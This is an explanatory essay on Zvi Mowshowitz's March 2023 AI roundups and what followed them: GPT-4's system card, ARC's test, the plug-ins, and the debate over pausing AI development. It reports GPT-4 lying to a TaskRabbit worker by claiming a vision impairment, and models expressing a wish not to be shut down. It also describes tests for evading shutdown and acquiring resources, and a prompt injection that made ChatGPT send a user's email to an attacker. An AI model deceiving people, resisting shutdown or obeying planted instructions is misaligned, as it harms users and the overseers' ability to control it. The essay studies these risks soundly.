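# Zvi Mowshowitz's AI roundups of March 2023: GPT-4 and the pause letter

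## The weekly roundup: its form, its vocabulary and the products it covered

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, carries long commentaries on the news. In February 2023 he began a series of posts there, numbered "AI #1", "AI #2" and so on, each of which collects and comments on about a week of news on artificial intelligence. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which introduced a mass public to large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. By the fifth roundup, at the end of March, Mowshowitz was covering OpenAI's stronger model GPT-4, Google's chatbot Bard, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and an article in TIME in which the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a shutdown.

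Mowshowitz came to AI from outside the field. He had earlier written a series of posts about Covid, and he belongs to the community around LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk that Yudkowsky founded. His work is to read a great deal quickly and report what matters. Labenz (2023) introduced him in the podcast interview *E44* as "an information hyperprocessor".

### From Sydney to a weekly series

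In February 2023, Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine Bing. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot, also known as Sydney, ranked its own rules above not harming them, insisted that the year was still 2022, or professed love for a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz gathered the transcripts and reactions in *AI #1* because his browser had filled up with them. He also listed five of his earlier posts on AI: "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day" (a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot past its restrictions), "Next Level Seinfeld", "Escape Velocity From Bullshit Jobs", a review of the film *M3GAN*, and a response to Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do.

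He also said that readers who had never seen LessWrong should be able to follow, and that he would leave out most news older than a week, most technical material and all speculation on how AGI might arrive. He called himself an amateur and warned that publishing fast left experts little time to correct him first. Some corrected him afterwards, and he was still editing the post when a copy went up on LessWrong.

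Mowshowitz advised against taking Sydney's talk of feelings in the Times transcript seriously, because a model that predicts text will supply the scene the questions call for. The reporter had asked about a "shadow self", a term from Jung, changed the subject when the answers turned hostile, and returned to it once the conversation was friendly again, as reporters also do with human sources. To explain Sydney's behavior, Mowshowitz quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed that it was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had rushed out with little or no reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the step that adjusts a trained model toward answers human raters prefer. In March Lizka, announcing GPT-4 on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted the confirmation that Bing ran on it, but the claim about hurried training remained a guess. One LessWrong reader later complained that neither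 company had ever explained what went wrong.

Mowshowitz's summary for *AI #2* began with four items. OpenAI had opened ChatGPT to outside programmers and cut the price by 90%. It had also published a statement of intent, "Planning for AGI and Beyond", which he welcomed as a step forward, though he thought its central safety strategy would not work. Elon Musk was looking to start another AI company, and Mowshowitz begged him not to. (Musk founded xAI that year.) The last item was Chinese censorship. Mowshowitz reasoned that no one can guarantee that a language model will never produce a forbidden sentence. If the authorities tolerated no mistakes, he concluded, Chinese companies could deploy nothing very useful, and the argument that China would otherwise get there first would lose its force. In 2026, however, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, some months behind the American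 leaders.

*AI #2* also contains an early statement of how Mowshowitz thinks about the odds of catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson had complained that the first roundup portrayed worriers as reasonable and optimists as foolish. Mowshowitz accepted the complaint as fair. He replied that a one-in-100,000 chance of AI destroying everything of value should not dominate anyone's thinking, however large the stakes, but that a 10% chance should, even though things would then probably turn out well. He himself thought catastrophe "highly probable (although not near certain)", and said it would be great news if an oracle told him the chance was exactly 10%, or even 50%. His argument supports giving the problem priority at any figure near 10%, but not his own much higher estimate, for which he offered no calculation.

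*AI #3* again led with a mixture of items. Meta had made its language model Llama available to researchers, and within a day anyone could download it from file-sharing networks. Google had reported strong results on medical questions. Yudkowsky had asked Microsoft to stop Sydney from claiming to be conscious, and the company acted within hours. Mowshowitz did not think Sydney was conscious, but suggested that a company unable to stop such claims had too little control over its product to offer it to the public.

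The post also discusses a study by Noy and Zhang, in which 444 college-educated professionals were given writing tasks and a random half could use ChatGPT. That half finished 0.8 standard deviations faster and scored 0.4 standard deviations higher, and the gap between weak and strong writers narrowed. Mowshowitz looked for a weakness in the result and found one in the follow-up. Two weeks later, only 33% of the treated group were using ChatGPT in their actual jobs. He concluded that the experiment's tasks were unusually well suited to generic answers, whereas real work depends on details that the chatbot lacked.

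He gave the most weight, however, to a theory, the "Waluigi Effect", from a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo. The name comes from Nintendo's games, where Waluigi is the villainous double of the good-natured Luigi. The argument runs as follows:

- To predict text well, a model has to simulate whoever might have written it.
- Training that describes a helpful, honest character (Luigi) therefore also describes the opposite character, since one only has to flip the sign on each trait.
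- Fiction is full of villains who pass for heroes, so polite behaviour never rules the villain out, while a single nasty remark can rule the hero out.
- Once such a remark occurs, the model predicts more of the same, and the conversation rarely finds its way back.

If this is right, RLHF selects for characters who look good to raters, including disguised villains. Mowshowitz thought this theory was by far the best explanation for Sydney's hostility and for why certain jailbreaks worked. He also cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which larger models, and models with more RLHF, more often gave answers expressing a wish not to be shut down. Those results fit the theory, but they would also fit several others, and most of the case for it was an explanation of transcripts that everybody had already seen. When he polled his followers, only 25% accepted the underlying idea that a language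 model simulates the sources of its text.

### The settled form

In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the structure was "getting settled". That post had sixteen sections on current developments, then eight on the danger that AI destroys everything of value, then jokes. GPT-4 changed the order slightly in *AI #4*, which had 33 sections, because Mowshowitz put the safety questions about the new model near the front, next to his coverage of the model itself. The general sections on risk still came late, from 24 to 32, and "The Lighter Side" closed the post. *AI #5* had 31 numbered sections and returned to the earlier pattern: capabilities from 2 to 23, existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) from 24 to 30, and jokes at 31.

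Several headings recur from week to week. The first roundup's contents list already includes "They Took Our Jobs!", "Botpocalypse Soon?" and "Mundane Utility", along with a section for arguments about AI risk that Mowshowitz considers bad. Later posts add "The Art of the Jailbreak" and "Fun with Image Generation". He tells readers which sections to skip to, and a regular reader can follow one subject, such as employment, across the roundups.

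Mowshowitz gave subjects too large for a roundup their own posts. In the week of *AI #5* he wrote separate posts on ChatGPT's plug-ins, a Microsoft paper about GPT-4, an essay by the economist Tyler Cowen and the pause letter, and he left the TIME article for the following week. He makes his sustained arguments in these posts. In a roundup he gives most items a quotation and a paragraph, sometimes only a joke, and his judgments are quicker.

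Commenters corrected some of what Mowshowitz wrote. In the LessWrong copy of *AI #4*, he told readers there that they were not his main audience and asked how to improve. One of them pointed out that he had read a graph backwards, and he fixed it. Mowshowitz had also passed on the explanation that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, kept quiet about OpenAI's founding for fear of retaliation. Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he had held back because he had some hope of a good outcome, and that he now regretted it.

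The weekly roundups kept their format and passed number 100 in early 2025. In November 2026 Mowshowitz was still reviewing the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Mundane utility and NotKillEveryoneism

"Mundane utility" is his phrase for the ordinary practical usefulness of AI systems, such as helping with homework, summarizing a long document, or turning blunt notes into a polite email. The word "mundane" separates this usefulness from the question of what much more powerful systems might do to the world, so he can praise a product in one section and fear its successors in another. He did not exaggerate the usefulness, and reported in *AI #4* that ChatGPT helped with his own writing only when he needed to look things up.

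Its counterpart is "NotKillEveryoneism", which he defined in the same post as the observation that "there is a good chance AI might kill everyone", or do something comparably final, and that this would be bad. The term is deliberately clumsy. "AI safety" had come to cover the prevention of offensive or legally awkward output, and he summarized OpenAI's use of "safety" as "not saying bad words". A company could report great progress on this kind of safety without doing anything to prevent extinction. His response to Microsoft's layoff of its ethics and society team illustrates the difference. The team had warned that Bing's image generator could imitate living artists. Mowshowitz worries about AI more than most people do, but he saw little loss in the layoff because the team's plans had nothing to do with keeping humanity alive.

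A separate word makes clear which danger is under discussion, but it also makes the other dangers easy to dismiss. He dismissed them when he said, without giving evidence, that he expected no gain in human welfare from the ambitious plans of people concerned with AI ethics.

*AI #4* relied partly on a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace to judge whether the "good chance" is real. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the share who put it at 50% or more had risen from 3% to 9% in six years. Two questions explicitly about extinction or permanent disempowerment produced medians of 5% and 10%. Mowshowitz inferred that the typical respondent had not thought hard about the number, and he allowed that worried researchers might have been more likely to answer. Neither point troubled him much, because he argued that people should do the same things whether the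 true figure is 7% or 14%, so long as it is not tiny.

### Bard

Google opened the waiting list for Bard on 21 March 2023, an hour after *AI #4* appeared, and Mowshowitz had access three hours later. He tested it by asking it questions and comparing notes with people on Twitter. When asked why Bill Clinton had lost the 1992 presidential election, which he won, Bard accepted the premise and answered that the Lewinsky scandal had hurt him, though the scandal happened years later. It also invented sources and gave bad walking directions. Mowshowitz found Bard "much less capable" than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and did not think the two were remotely close.

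Mowshowitz still kept using Bard. It had current information, used a calculator without being asked, often understood what he wanted, and helped his eight-year-old son with homework. Most of his everyday questions did not need a better model. His evidence is personal experience and a handful of screenshots, with no benchmark, but the gap he describes was wide enough to notice in casual use.

Bard was surprisingly weak for a Google product, and Mowshowitz at first missed the explanation in the company's own announcement. Bard ran on a "lightweight" version of LaMDA, Google's conversational model, because a smaller model needs less computing power and could serve more people, whose feedback Google wanted. Mowshowitz inferred that Google had to collect user data fast, because it had almost none while OpenAI had months of it from ChatGPT, and that even Google had other uses for its computers.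 He thought the choice sensible, provided that not too many people dismissed Bard in the meantime. A news report that employees were already testing a stronger version was consistent with this account.

Google never charged for Bard, though Mowshowitz wrote that it would cost $10 a month, compared with $20 for the paid version of ChatGPT. Google introduced its first paid tier in February 2024, when it renamed the product Gemini and sold access to a stronger model for $19.99 a month.

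Mowshowitz's optimism about Google proved more accurate. He called Bard terrible but wrote that the company "has what it takes", and in 2026 Gemini 4 is among the strongest public models, alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Office software, Alpaca and the lasting advantage

Mowshowitz thought two announcements that month mattered more than people noticed while their attention was on Bard. On 14 March, the day of GPT-4's release, Google said it would build generative AI into Workspace, its suite of email, documents, spreadsheets and video calls. Two days later Microsoft announced similar features for Word, Excel and Outlook under the name Microsoft 365 Copilot. Neither product was on sale yet. Microsoft was testing Copilot with 20 companies, which were not talking about it.

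He wanted to know who would make money from AI, and he began with what a competitor can copy. In his account, a company first trains a base model on an enormous body of text, which is the expensive part. It then uses RLHF and similar methods to make the model answer questions helpfully. Special prompts or further tuning then adapt the model to a particular use. Researchers at Stanford had just shown how cheaply an outsider can imitate the helpfulness. For about $100, they trained Meta's Llama further on 52,000 pairs of inputs and outputs from GPT-3.5. The resulting model, Alpaca, performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on one test of following instructions.

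Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quoted at length, concluded that any company that sells access to its model also lets competitors collect the examples they need to clone its behaviour. In his view, the company can stay profitable only if it has some other advantage, hides its model's outputs, or wins in court against the imitators.

The $100 covered only the imitation, since Meta had already paid for the base model, and one test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. When Mowshowitz asked Labenz about such copying, Labenz doubted that it would work outside narrow domains without far more examples. Mowshowitz answered that more examples are easy to get and that a narrow domain is often all a customer wants. A week later he could point to Dolly, which was trained to follow instructions in three hours and had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with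 175 billion for GPT-3. Dolly strengthens the claim that training a model to follow instructions is cheap, but it doesn't make the knowledge in the base model any cheaper to produce. Mowshowitz had always allowed that a company with a better base model keeps an advantage.

He thought rivals also could not copy context, meaning a user's own mail, documents, calendar and habits. An assistant that already has these can draft a reply that fits, but with one in a separate window the user has to explain the whole situation each time, and most people will not bother. In *AI #2* he described trying Lex, a word processor with a built-in AI writer, and going back to Google Docs because its ordinary features were better and Lex's AI did not make up the difference. He thought a start-up must either stay ten times better at the AI part or rebuild the entire product.

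Security was another reason Mowshowitz wanted to rely on a single company. Start-ups were offering assistants that would act across all of a person's accounts, and he stayed off the waiting list for one that tempted him because each additional company holding a person's passwords gives hackers another target. He accepted that at least one company would have to hold his.

He therefore expected whole software suites to compete in a "winner take all" contest, with customers moving their email, spreadsheets and meetings to the suite with the better AI. He told the head of the company making his digital card game to prepare to move its work.

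Mowshowitz's reasoning about convenience has held up better than his forecast of a single winner. Google and Microsoft both still sell office suites with AI inside, and OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI companies without owning a comparable suite. He also misjudged the price, saying in *AI #5* that he would be very surprised if these were premium products. When Copilot went on general sale to businesses that November, Microsoft charged $30 per user per month on top of the ordinary subscription.

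### Midjourney, Claude and Anthropic's plan

Mowshowitz wrote less about image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions. Midjourney released its fifth version in the same week as GPT-4, and Schonauer (2023), in *State of the Art, 1*, a column for photographers, suggested that it might be the scarier of the two. Mowshowitz noted that generators had mostly stopped drawing deformed hands, and that for the first time he had mistaken a real photograph for a Midjourney image. He was cheerful about artists' prospects, since someone would still have to know what was worth making. A reader on LessWrong objected that artists' earnings depend largely on a manual skill that takes years to acquire, and that the software makes this skill unnecessary. Mowshowitz expected there to be work for artists, but his post doesn't address who will do it or how much they will earn.

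Mowshowitz gave one short paragraph to Claude, the chatbot from Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. He wrote that Claude seemed to misbehave less than its rivals, though perhaps people had not yet tried very hard to make it misbehave, and that someone had already got it to explain how to hotwire a car.

Mowshowitz wrote much more about the safety plan that Anthropic published on 8 March. The plan describes three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, safety takes a great deal of science and engineering. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system more capable than humans, and Anthropic's task would be to prove this so that people stop building one. He ruled out the first, called the second "super optimistic", and placed himself between the second and the third.

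Anthropic argues that it needs to build large models itself because some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers limited to small ones would, on this view, be studying the wrong thing. Mowshowitz objected that building such models speeds up the race Anthropic says it fears, although he gave the company credit for holding Claude back for almost a year. His more fundamental objection was that learning by experiment requires failures to show up while people can still recover from them. He expected methods that work on existing models to fail once a system becomes powerful enough for failure to be final. Even so, he judged the plan "about as good as one could have hoped for". He was least dismissive of the proposal to reward a model for reasoning in ways people can follow, instead of for results alone, because he was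 not sure it would fail.

The best reply to his objection came from a member of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose plan he had criticised in the same post for depending on too many hopes. Commenting in a personal capacity on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post, the researcher said that their methods only had to work during training, when a model was just beginning to show signs of deception, to keep it from becoming a hostile superintelligence. At that stage, "the superintelligence would defeat your technique" is no argument, because there is no superintelligence yet. This answers the objection only if the early signs can be found and developers act on them. The researcher thought that catching early deception made the bad outcome less likely, but Mowshowitz expected a capable model to have learned to hide its deception.

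## What counts as testing a model for danger: GPT-4's system card and the plug-ins

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to paying ChatGPT users and some outside programmers. The model accepted images as well as text and was much stronger than GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam in the top 10% of test takers, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could judge GPT-4 only by using it or reading what OpenAI chose to publish.

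OpenAI also published a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, how it tested the model and what safeguards it added. Mowshowitz discussed the card in four sections of *AI #4*. He thought most of it dealt with embarrassing or illegal output, while a short part near the middle dealt with the danger that worried him.

### Refusals, errors and confidence

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. Mowshowitz restated this as "default fun is down 82%". His serious objection was that jailbreaks still worked, as OpenAI admitted, and he expected them to keep working unless somebody made an unforeseen discovery. He thought a model that refuses most people but complies with a determined one is not safe in any meaningful sense. That is right about determined attackers, but the reduction still matters for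 casual misuse because most people never look for a jailbreak.

He also thought refusals had a downside, because somebody trying to stop money laundering needs much the same information as the launderer. An early version had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The released version gave a warning and then answered, which he approved of. But he thought OpenAI had missed a danger with weapons. A person researching a weapon normally leaves traces with search engines and suppliers, and a chatbot would let that person do much of the work unobserved.

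OpenAI gave two figures for hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding "open-domain" hallucinations, which are false claims about the world in general. It scored 29 points higher at avoiding "closed-domain" ones, which add something that isn't in the text the model was given. Mowshowitz was unsure what the 19 meant and guessed 19% fewer hallucinations. OpenAI had measured accuracy, the share of answers that agreed with an ideal human response. If GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-4 would have answered 69 correctly, reducing wrong answers by more than a third. But OpenAI had designed the questions to trip models up, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter an error.

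Users therefore needed to know which answers to check. GPT-4's confidence became a worse guide to this after RLHF, which Mowshowitz considered an important failure. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so about 800 of 1,000 answers given with 80% confidence should be right. OpenAI tested this on multiple-choice questions by comparing the probability GPT-4 assigned to each option from A to D with how often that option was correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before RLHF and 7.4 afterwards.

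Mowshowitz thought the second graph looked like human judgment. People tend to sort chances into a few bins such as "highly unlikely", "50/50" and "probably", and he inferred that human raters had passed this habit on to the model. He predicted that RLHF would strengthen other human errors too, such as the sunk cost fallacy. As a remedy, he proposed having the RLHF model write the answer, having the original model estimate how likely it is to be right, and colouring each claim on the screen accordingly.

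OpenAI's graphs show that calibration got worse, but not why. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had reported similar damage in 2022. Their simpler explanation was that training that rewards certain answers makes a model put too much probability on them. Spreading the probabilities out again with one uniform correction largely repaired the calibration. This result supports Mowshowitz's hope that the lost information is recoverable, but gives less support to the idea that the model had picked up human biases.

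Mowshowitz was kinder about OpenAI's attempt to predict GPT-4's abilities before training had finished. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and most of the predictions were accurate. He took this to mean that the company had preferred predictable methods to possibly stronger ones, which he called "an important kind of real safety". He also recognized that the method works only on problems that the smaller models sometimes solve, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest programming problems out of its forecast. The method cannot predict an ability that the smaller models lack altogether, so somebody has to test the large model for it directly.

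### The ARC test

OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to test for one such ability. ARC is a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI. Its evaluation team, led by Beth Barnes, later became METR. Barnes explained in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* that the team was looking for the ability to gain resources and evade human oversight without help. OpenAI was concerned because money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its developers had trained it to do.

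GPT-4 only produces text, so ARC first had to turn it into something that could act. The team put the model in a simple loop: GPT-4 wrote a command, a computer ran it, and GPT-4 read the output and wrote the next command. The model could also reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The team broke this down into smaller tasks. In a later, fuller round, it tested four agents built from GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks, ranging from finding information in a set of files to carrying out a complete phishing attack, and the agents completed only the easiest ones.

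In an episode that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. ARC had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

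ARC later clarified that GPT-4 had no working web browser during this task, so a researcher carried out its instructions and described the pages to it. The episode is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie to help it finish a task, but not that it could have hired anyone by itself. For comparison, Mowshowitz suggested having a human make the same request about thirty times to see how many workers asked for a reason at all. He predicted that most would help even if the replies obviously came from a machine.

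ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for these tasks), as a malicious user might one day do, and never had access to the final version. OpenAI acknowledged that the released model solved problems better and could take in more text at once, and that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions.

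### "Probably" and the rehearsal

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources autonomously. The word "probably" appalled Mowshowitz, who compared it to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere. He thought a company should be able to write "almost certainly" before releasing such a model, though he did not ask for a probability of zero, which no evidence can deliver.

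In the same post, he said he was "very pleased" that the test had happened. He called it the "first serious rehearsal" and said it would have been entirely inadequate "if this was the moment that mattered", which he thought it definitely wasn't.

I think these judgments mostly fit together if the complaint is about OpenAI's rule for release and the praise is for the test as a rehearsal. A company that releases a harmless model on the strength of a "probably" may do the same with a dangerous one, and people who have run one test will run the next one better. But Mowshowitz's own certainty that GPT-4 was harmless cannot have come from ARC's test, since he thought the missing access had destroyed much of its practical value. It must have come from what he knew of the model generally. OpenAI knew at least as much, so its "probably" may have been cautious wording rather than real doubt. People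 can also practise bad habits in a rehearsal, and in this one OpenAI tested one version of the model and then released an improved one.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, thought the test came too late. ARC had written that if GPT-4 or Claude had shown the dangerous abilities, it expected the companies to secure and contain the models immediately. Wentworth replied that by then the time to stop would probably have passed. Developers give some systems internet access during training, and users find ways to make a model more capable after its release. He wanted companies to withhold even a model that fell slightly short of fully demonstrating the abilities. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that once a model comes anywhere near the threshold, even training its successor is highly dangerous.

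Christiano conceded most of this. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, he said that the evaluations did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning might be the most important omission. He wanted thorough evaluations to inform decisions before training and before deployment, and saw this round as practice for the people and institutions that would run them. Barnes also described it as a trial run. Neither claimed that the test could have stopped a dangerous model. In his late-March post on the pause letter, which called for shared safety protocols, Mowshowitz summed up the criticisms as "too early, too little, too late". The test came before OpenAI had finished improving the model, it did not include fine-tuning, and it followed the training that would have created the danger.

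Later events have made Wentworth's worry more concrete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. These models were not trying to replicate, but the harm happened during testing, before any decision about release could have prevented it.

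### The forecasters' advice

OpenAI also asked whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies and lower their safety standards. It recruited expert forecasters to estimate how changes to the launch would affect this "acceleration risk". The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce the risk. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work. It replied that quiet announcements have limited effect when a product has striking new abilities that anyone can try.

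Mowshowitz appreciated that OpenAI had asked the forecasters, but he turned the passage into a comic dialogue in which they suggest a delay and OpenAI answers, "Yeah, sorry. No." The joke is fair about the outcome, since OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March with a good deal of publicity. But OpenAI did not publish how large an effect the forecasters expected, so outsiders can't tell whether waiting six months would have made much difference. AI companies were certainly already competing. Willison (2023), a programmer who keeps a dated log of AI news, recorded that Anthropic released Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of four people whom OpenAI credited with the forecasting work, left the company in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI.

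### The plug-ins

On 23 March, nine days after releasing GPT-4, OpenAI announced plug-ins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. GPT-4 had little information about events after September 2021 and could not act outside its chat window. With plug-ins it could search the web, book travel through Expedia, order groceries through Instacart, do exact mathematics through Wolfram and run Python programs it had written. Zapier, another of the first partners, linked it to a user's email, documents and other accounts.

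OpenAI's own testers had found that plug-ins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions and misuse the information sent to them. They had also managed prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in text that the model will read. OpenAI responded with several limits:

- The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms or otherwise change anything on a site.
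- Searches went through Microsoft's Bing, with its filter for problematic content.
- Programs that ChatGPT wrote ran in a sealed environment with no internet access.

Mowshowitz wrote a companion post about the launch. He granted that the limits were real and made OpenAI's product somewhat less useful, but a user could get around them by adding a different plug-in, such as Zapier, which could act in a person's accounts even though the browser could not. Someone had also found more than 80 unannounced plug-ins that people could already use, because only the software on the user's side blocked them. He concluded that the testers had found plenty of problems but had looked for the wrong kind, and that OpenAI's commitment to moving slowly had become hard to believe. ARC had tested a model that needed a researcher to act as its browser, and OpenAI was now supplying customers with one.

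He then weakened his own case by noting that programmers with paid access to GPT-4 could already connect it to any tool and run it in a loop, so a dangerous GPT-4 would have been dangerous before the plug-ins. The plug-ins mainly changed how many people would do this, how much they would trust the results, and what habits everybody would form. At first he also assumed that OpenAI had merely given the model written instructions for using plug-ins, which any programmer could have done. A reader corrected him, citing Wolfram's announcement that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to recognise when to call on a plug-in. Outsiders could not easily copy that, so Mowshowitz revised the post to say that plug-ins went substantially beyond improvised alternatives. He still doubted that they changed what the model could fundamentally do.

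Some of his readers blamed the safety community instead. One argued that its members had spent years explaining why nobody could keep a superintelligence confined, and so had never campaigned for confining weaker systems. This reader thought it was odd to complain that OpenAI had not done something nobody had asked for. Another preferred that models fail publicly while the stakes were low. A third doubted that this would help, because people might get used to small failures and underestimate the larger risks.

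The security worry proved justified within weeks. In May 2023 the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions planted on a web page could make ChatGPT fetch a user's email through Zapier and send its contents to an attacker. Plug-ins lasted about a year. OpenAI closed them in spring 2024 in favour of custom versions of ChatGPT, and made browsing and running code standard features of the chatbot. Mowshowitz had wondered how long the browser would remain unable to submit anything. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that clicks buttons and fills in forms.

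### From ARC's test to METR's reviews

By 2026 the evaluators had moved from testing whether a model could do something dangerous to reviewing a company's whole argument that its models were safe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had used a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR was reassured in part by what had happened since the release, including the absence of reports that the model had automated any important field, but such evidence comes too late to inform a decision to release.

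The review closest in subject to ARC's test came in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered whether Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. ARC had run GPT-4 itself, but Barnes and her co-authors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Their best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

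This is close to the "probably" of 2023, though the evaluators now say themselves that the evidence is weak. Mowshowitz's way of judging had not changed much either. A week later, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

Access has improved since. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that month that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do, which raised questions about their independence. Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models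 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The limited abilities that reassured the October reviewers may therefore not be reassuring for much longer.

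## Whether to slow down: the reply to Tyler Cowen and the six-month pause letter

A test like ARC's can only find a danger in a model that somebody has already trained. In the last week of March 2023, Mowshowitz considered whether companies should hold off training stronger models. He first answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who wanted development to go on. Days later he defended, with reservations, an open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He rarely argues for slowing technology down, since he agrees with Cowen about almost every other technology and thinks governments usually do harm when they get in the way.

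### Cowen's argument

Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok. He begins with two features of nearly every living American's life: the United States has dominated much of the world, and no truly radical technological change has taken place. Americans have therefore lived in a bubble "outside of history", and AI is about to burst it. From there he argues as follows:

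- Nobody can predict the results of a radical technology beyond the short term. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. Every specific scenario for AI, extinction included, is therefore a distant possibility.
- The old stability is ending anyway. AI has arrived, and American dominance is under strain in Ukraine and Taiwan, so nobody can choose to stay put.
- Rivals will proceed. Countries that cannot make the United Nations work will not agree to stop, and if Americans wait they will get a "more Chinese version" of the problem of controlling AI.
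- AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks. If upheaval is coming regardless, people should at least get something for it.

Cowen concludes that "we should take the plunge". His main example is the printing press, which helped to bring about Europe's religious wars and spread the writings of Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone rerunning history would still choose to have it. Cowen does not oppose safety research and has paid for some of it, but he distrusts people who argue themselves into fear of extinction. He expects people to grow gloomier the longer they argue, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together.

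### Mowshowitz's answers

Mowshowitz replied to Cowen's essay line by line. He argued that people can often foresee the broad outcome even when they can't foresee the details. Somebody watching early humans master fire could have predicted that humans would multiply, dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals valued, but not which empires would arise.

His forecast for AI is equally broad. People will build something that is smarter and faster than they are and can be copied, and sooner or later somebody will give it an ambitious goal. Taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost any such goal, so by default the system will take control. Most of the futures it could then create contain nothing that humans value. He did not put the probability of this at 99%, but he denied that it was distant or that it rested on a long chain of assumptions.

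Part of his support for this is weak. He asked readers to consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds, and to notice how few would be good for humans. But developers train models on human writing and adjust the ones that behave badly, rather than drawing minds at random. Mowshowitz needs a reason to think that this selection will fail once a system is powerful enough. He believes it will, and wrote that present safety methods will stop working "at exactly the worst possible time", but he asserted this as a fact about the physical world without arguing for it there.

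Mowshowitz agreed with Cowen that stability was over and said he had no hope of preventing GPT-5, but he disagreed about what followed from this. Cowen had anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Mowshowitz answered that if everyone on Earth will eventually have to board some plane, the sensible thing now is to work on airplane safety. He also thought the printing press was a poor guide to AI, because it changed Europe so gradually that most people who lived between its invention and the Reformation would hardly have noticed.

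On China, he supposed for the sake of argument that an American AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one a 75% chance. It might then be right to build the American one first, but the 50% risk would remain, and disliking the alternative is no reason to treat that risk as nearly zero. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the race as evidence that AI is safe. He also questioned the race itself, doubting that China could do much more than imitate and refusing to assume that no deal was possible. His doubt about China now looks wrong, and rivals only months behind could undermine a long pause that only American companies observe.

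### Is uncertainty the same as safety?

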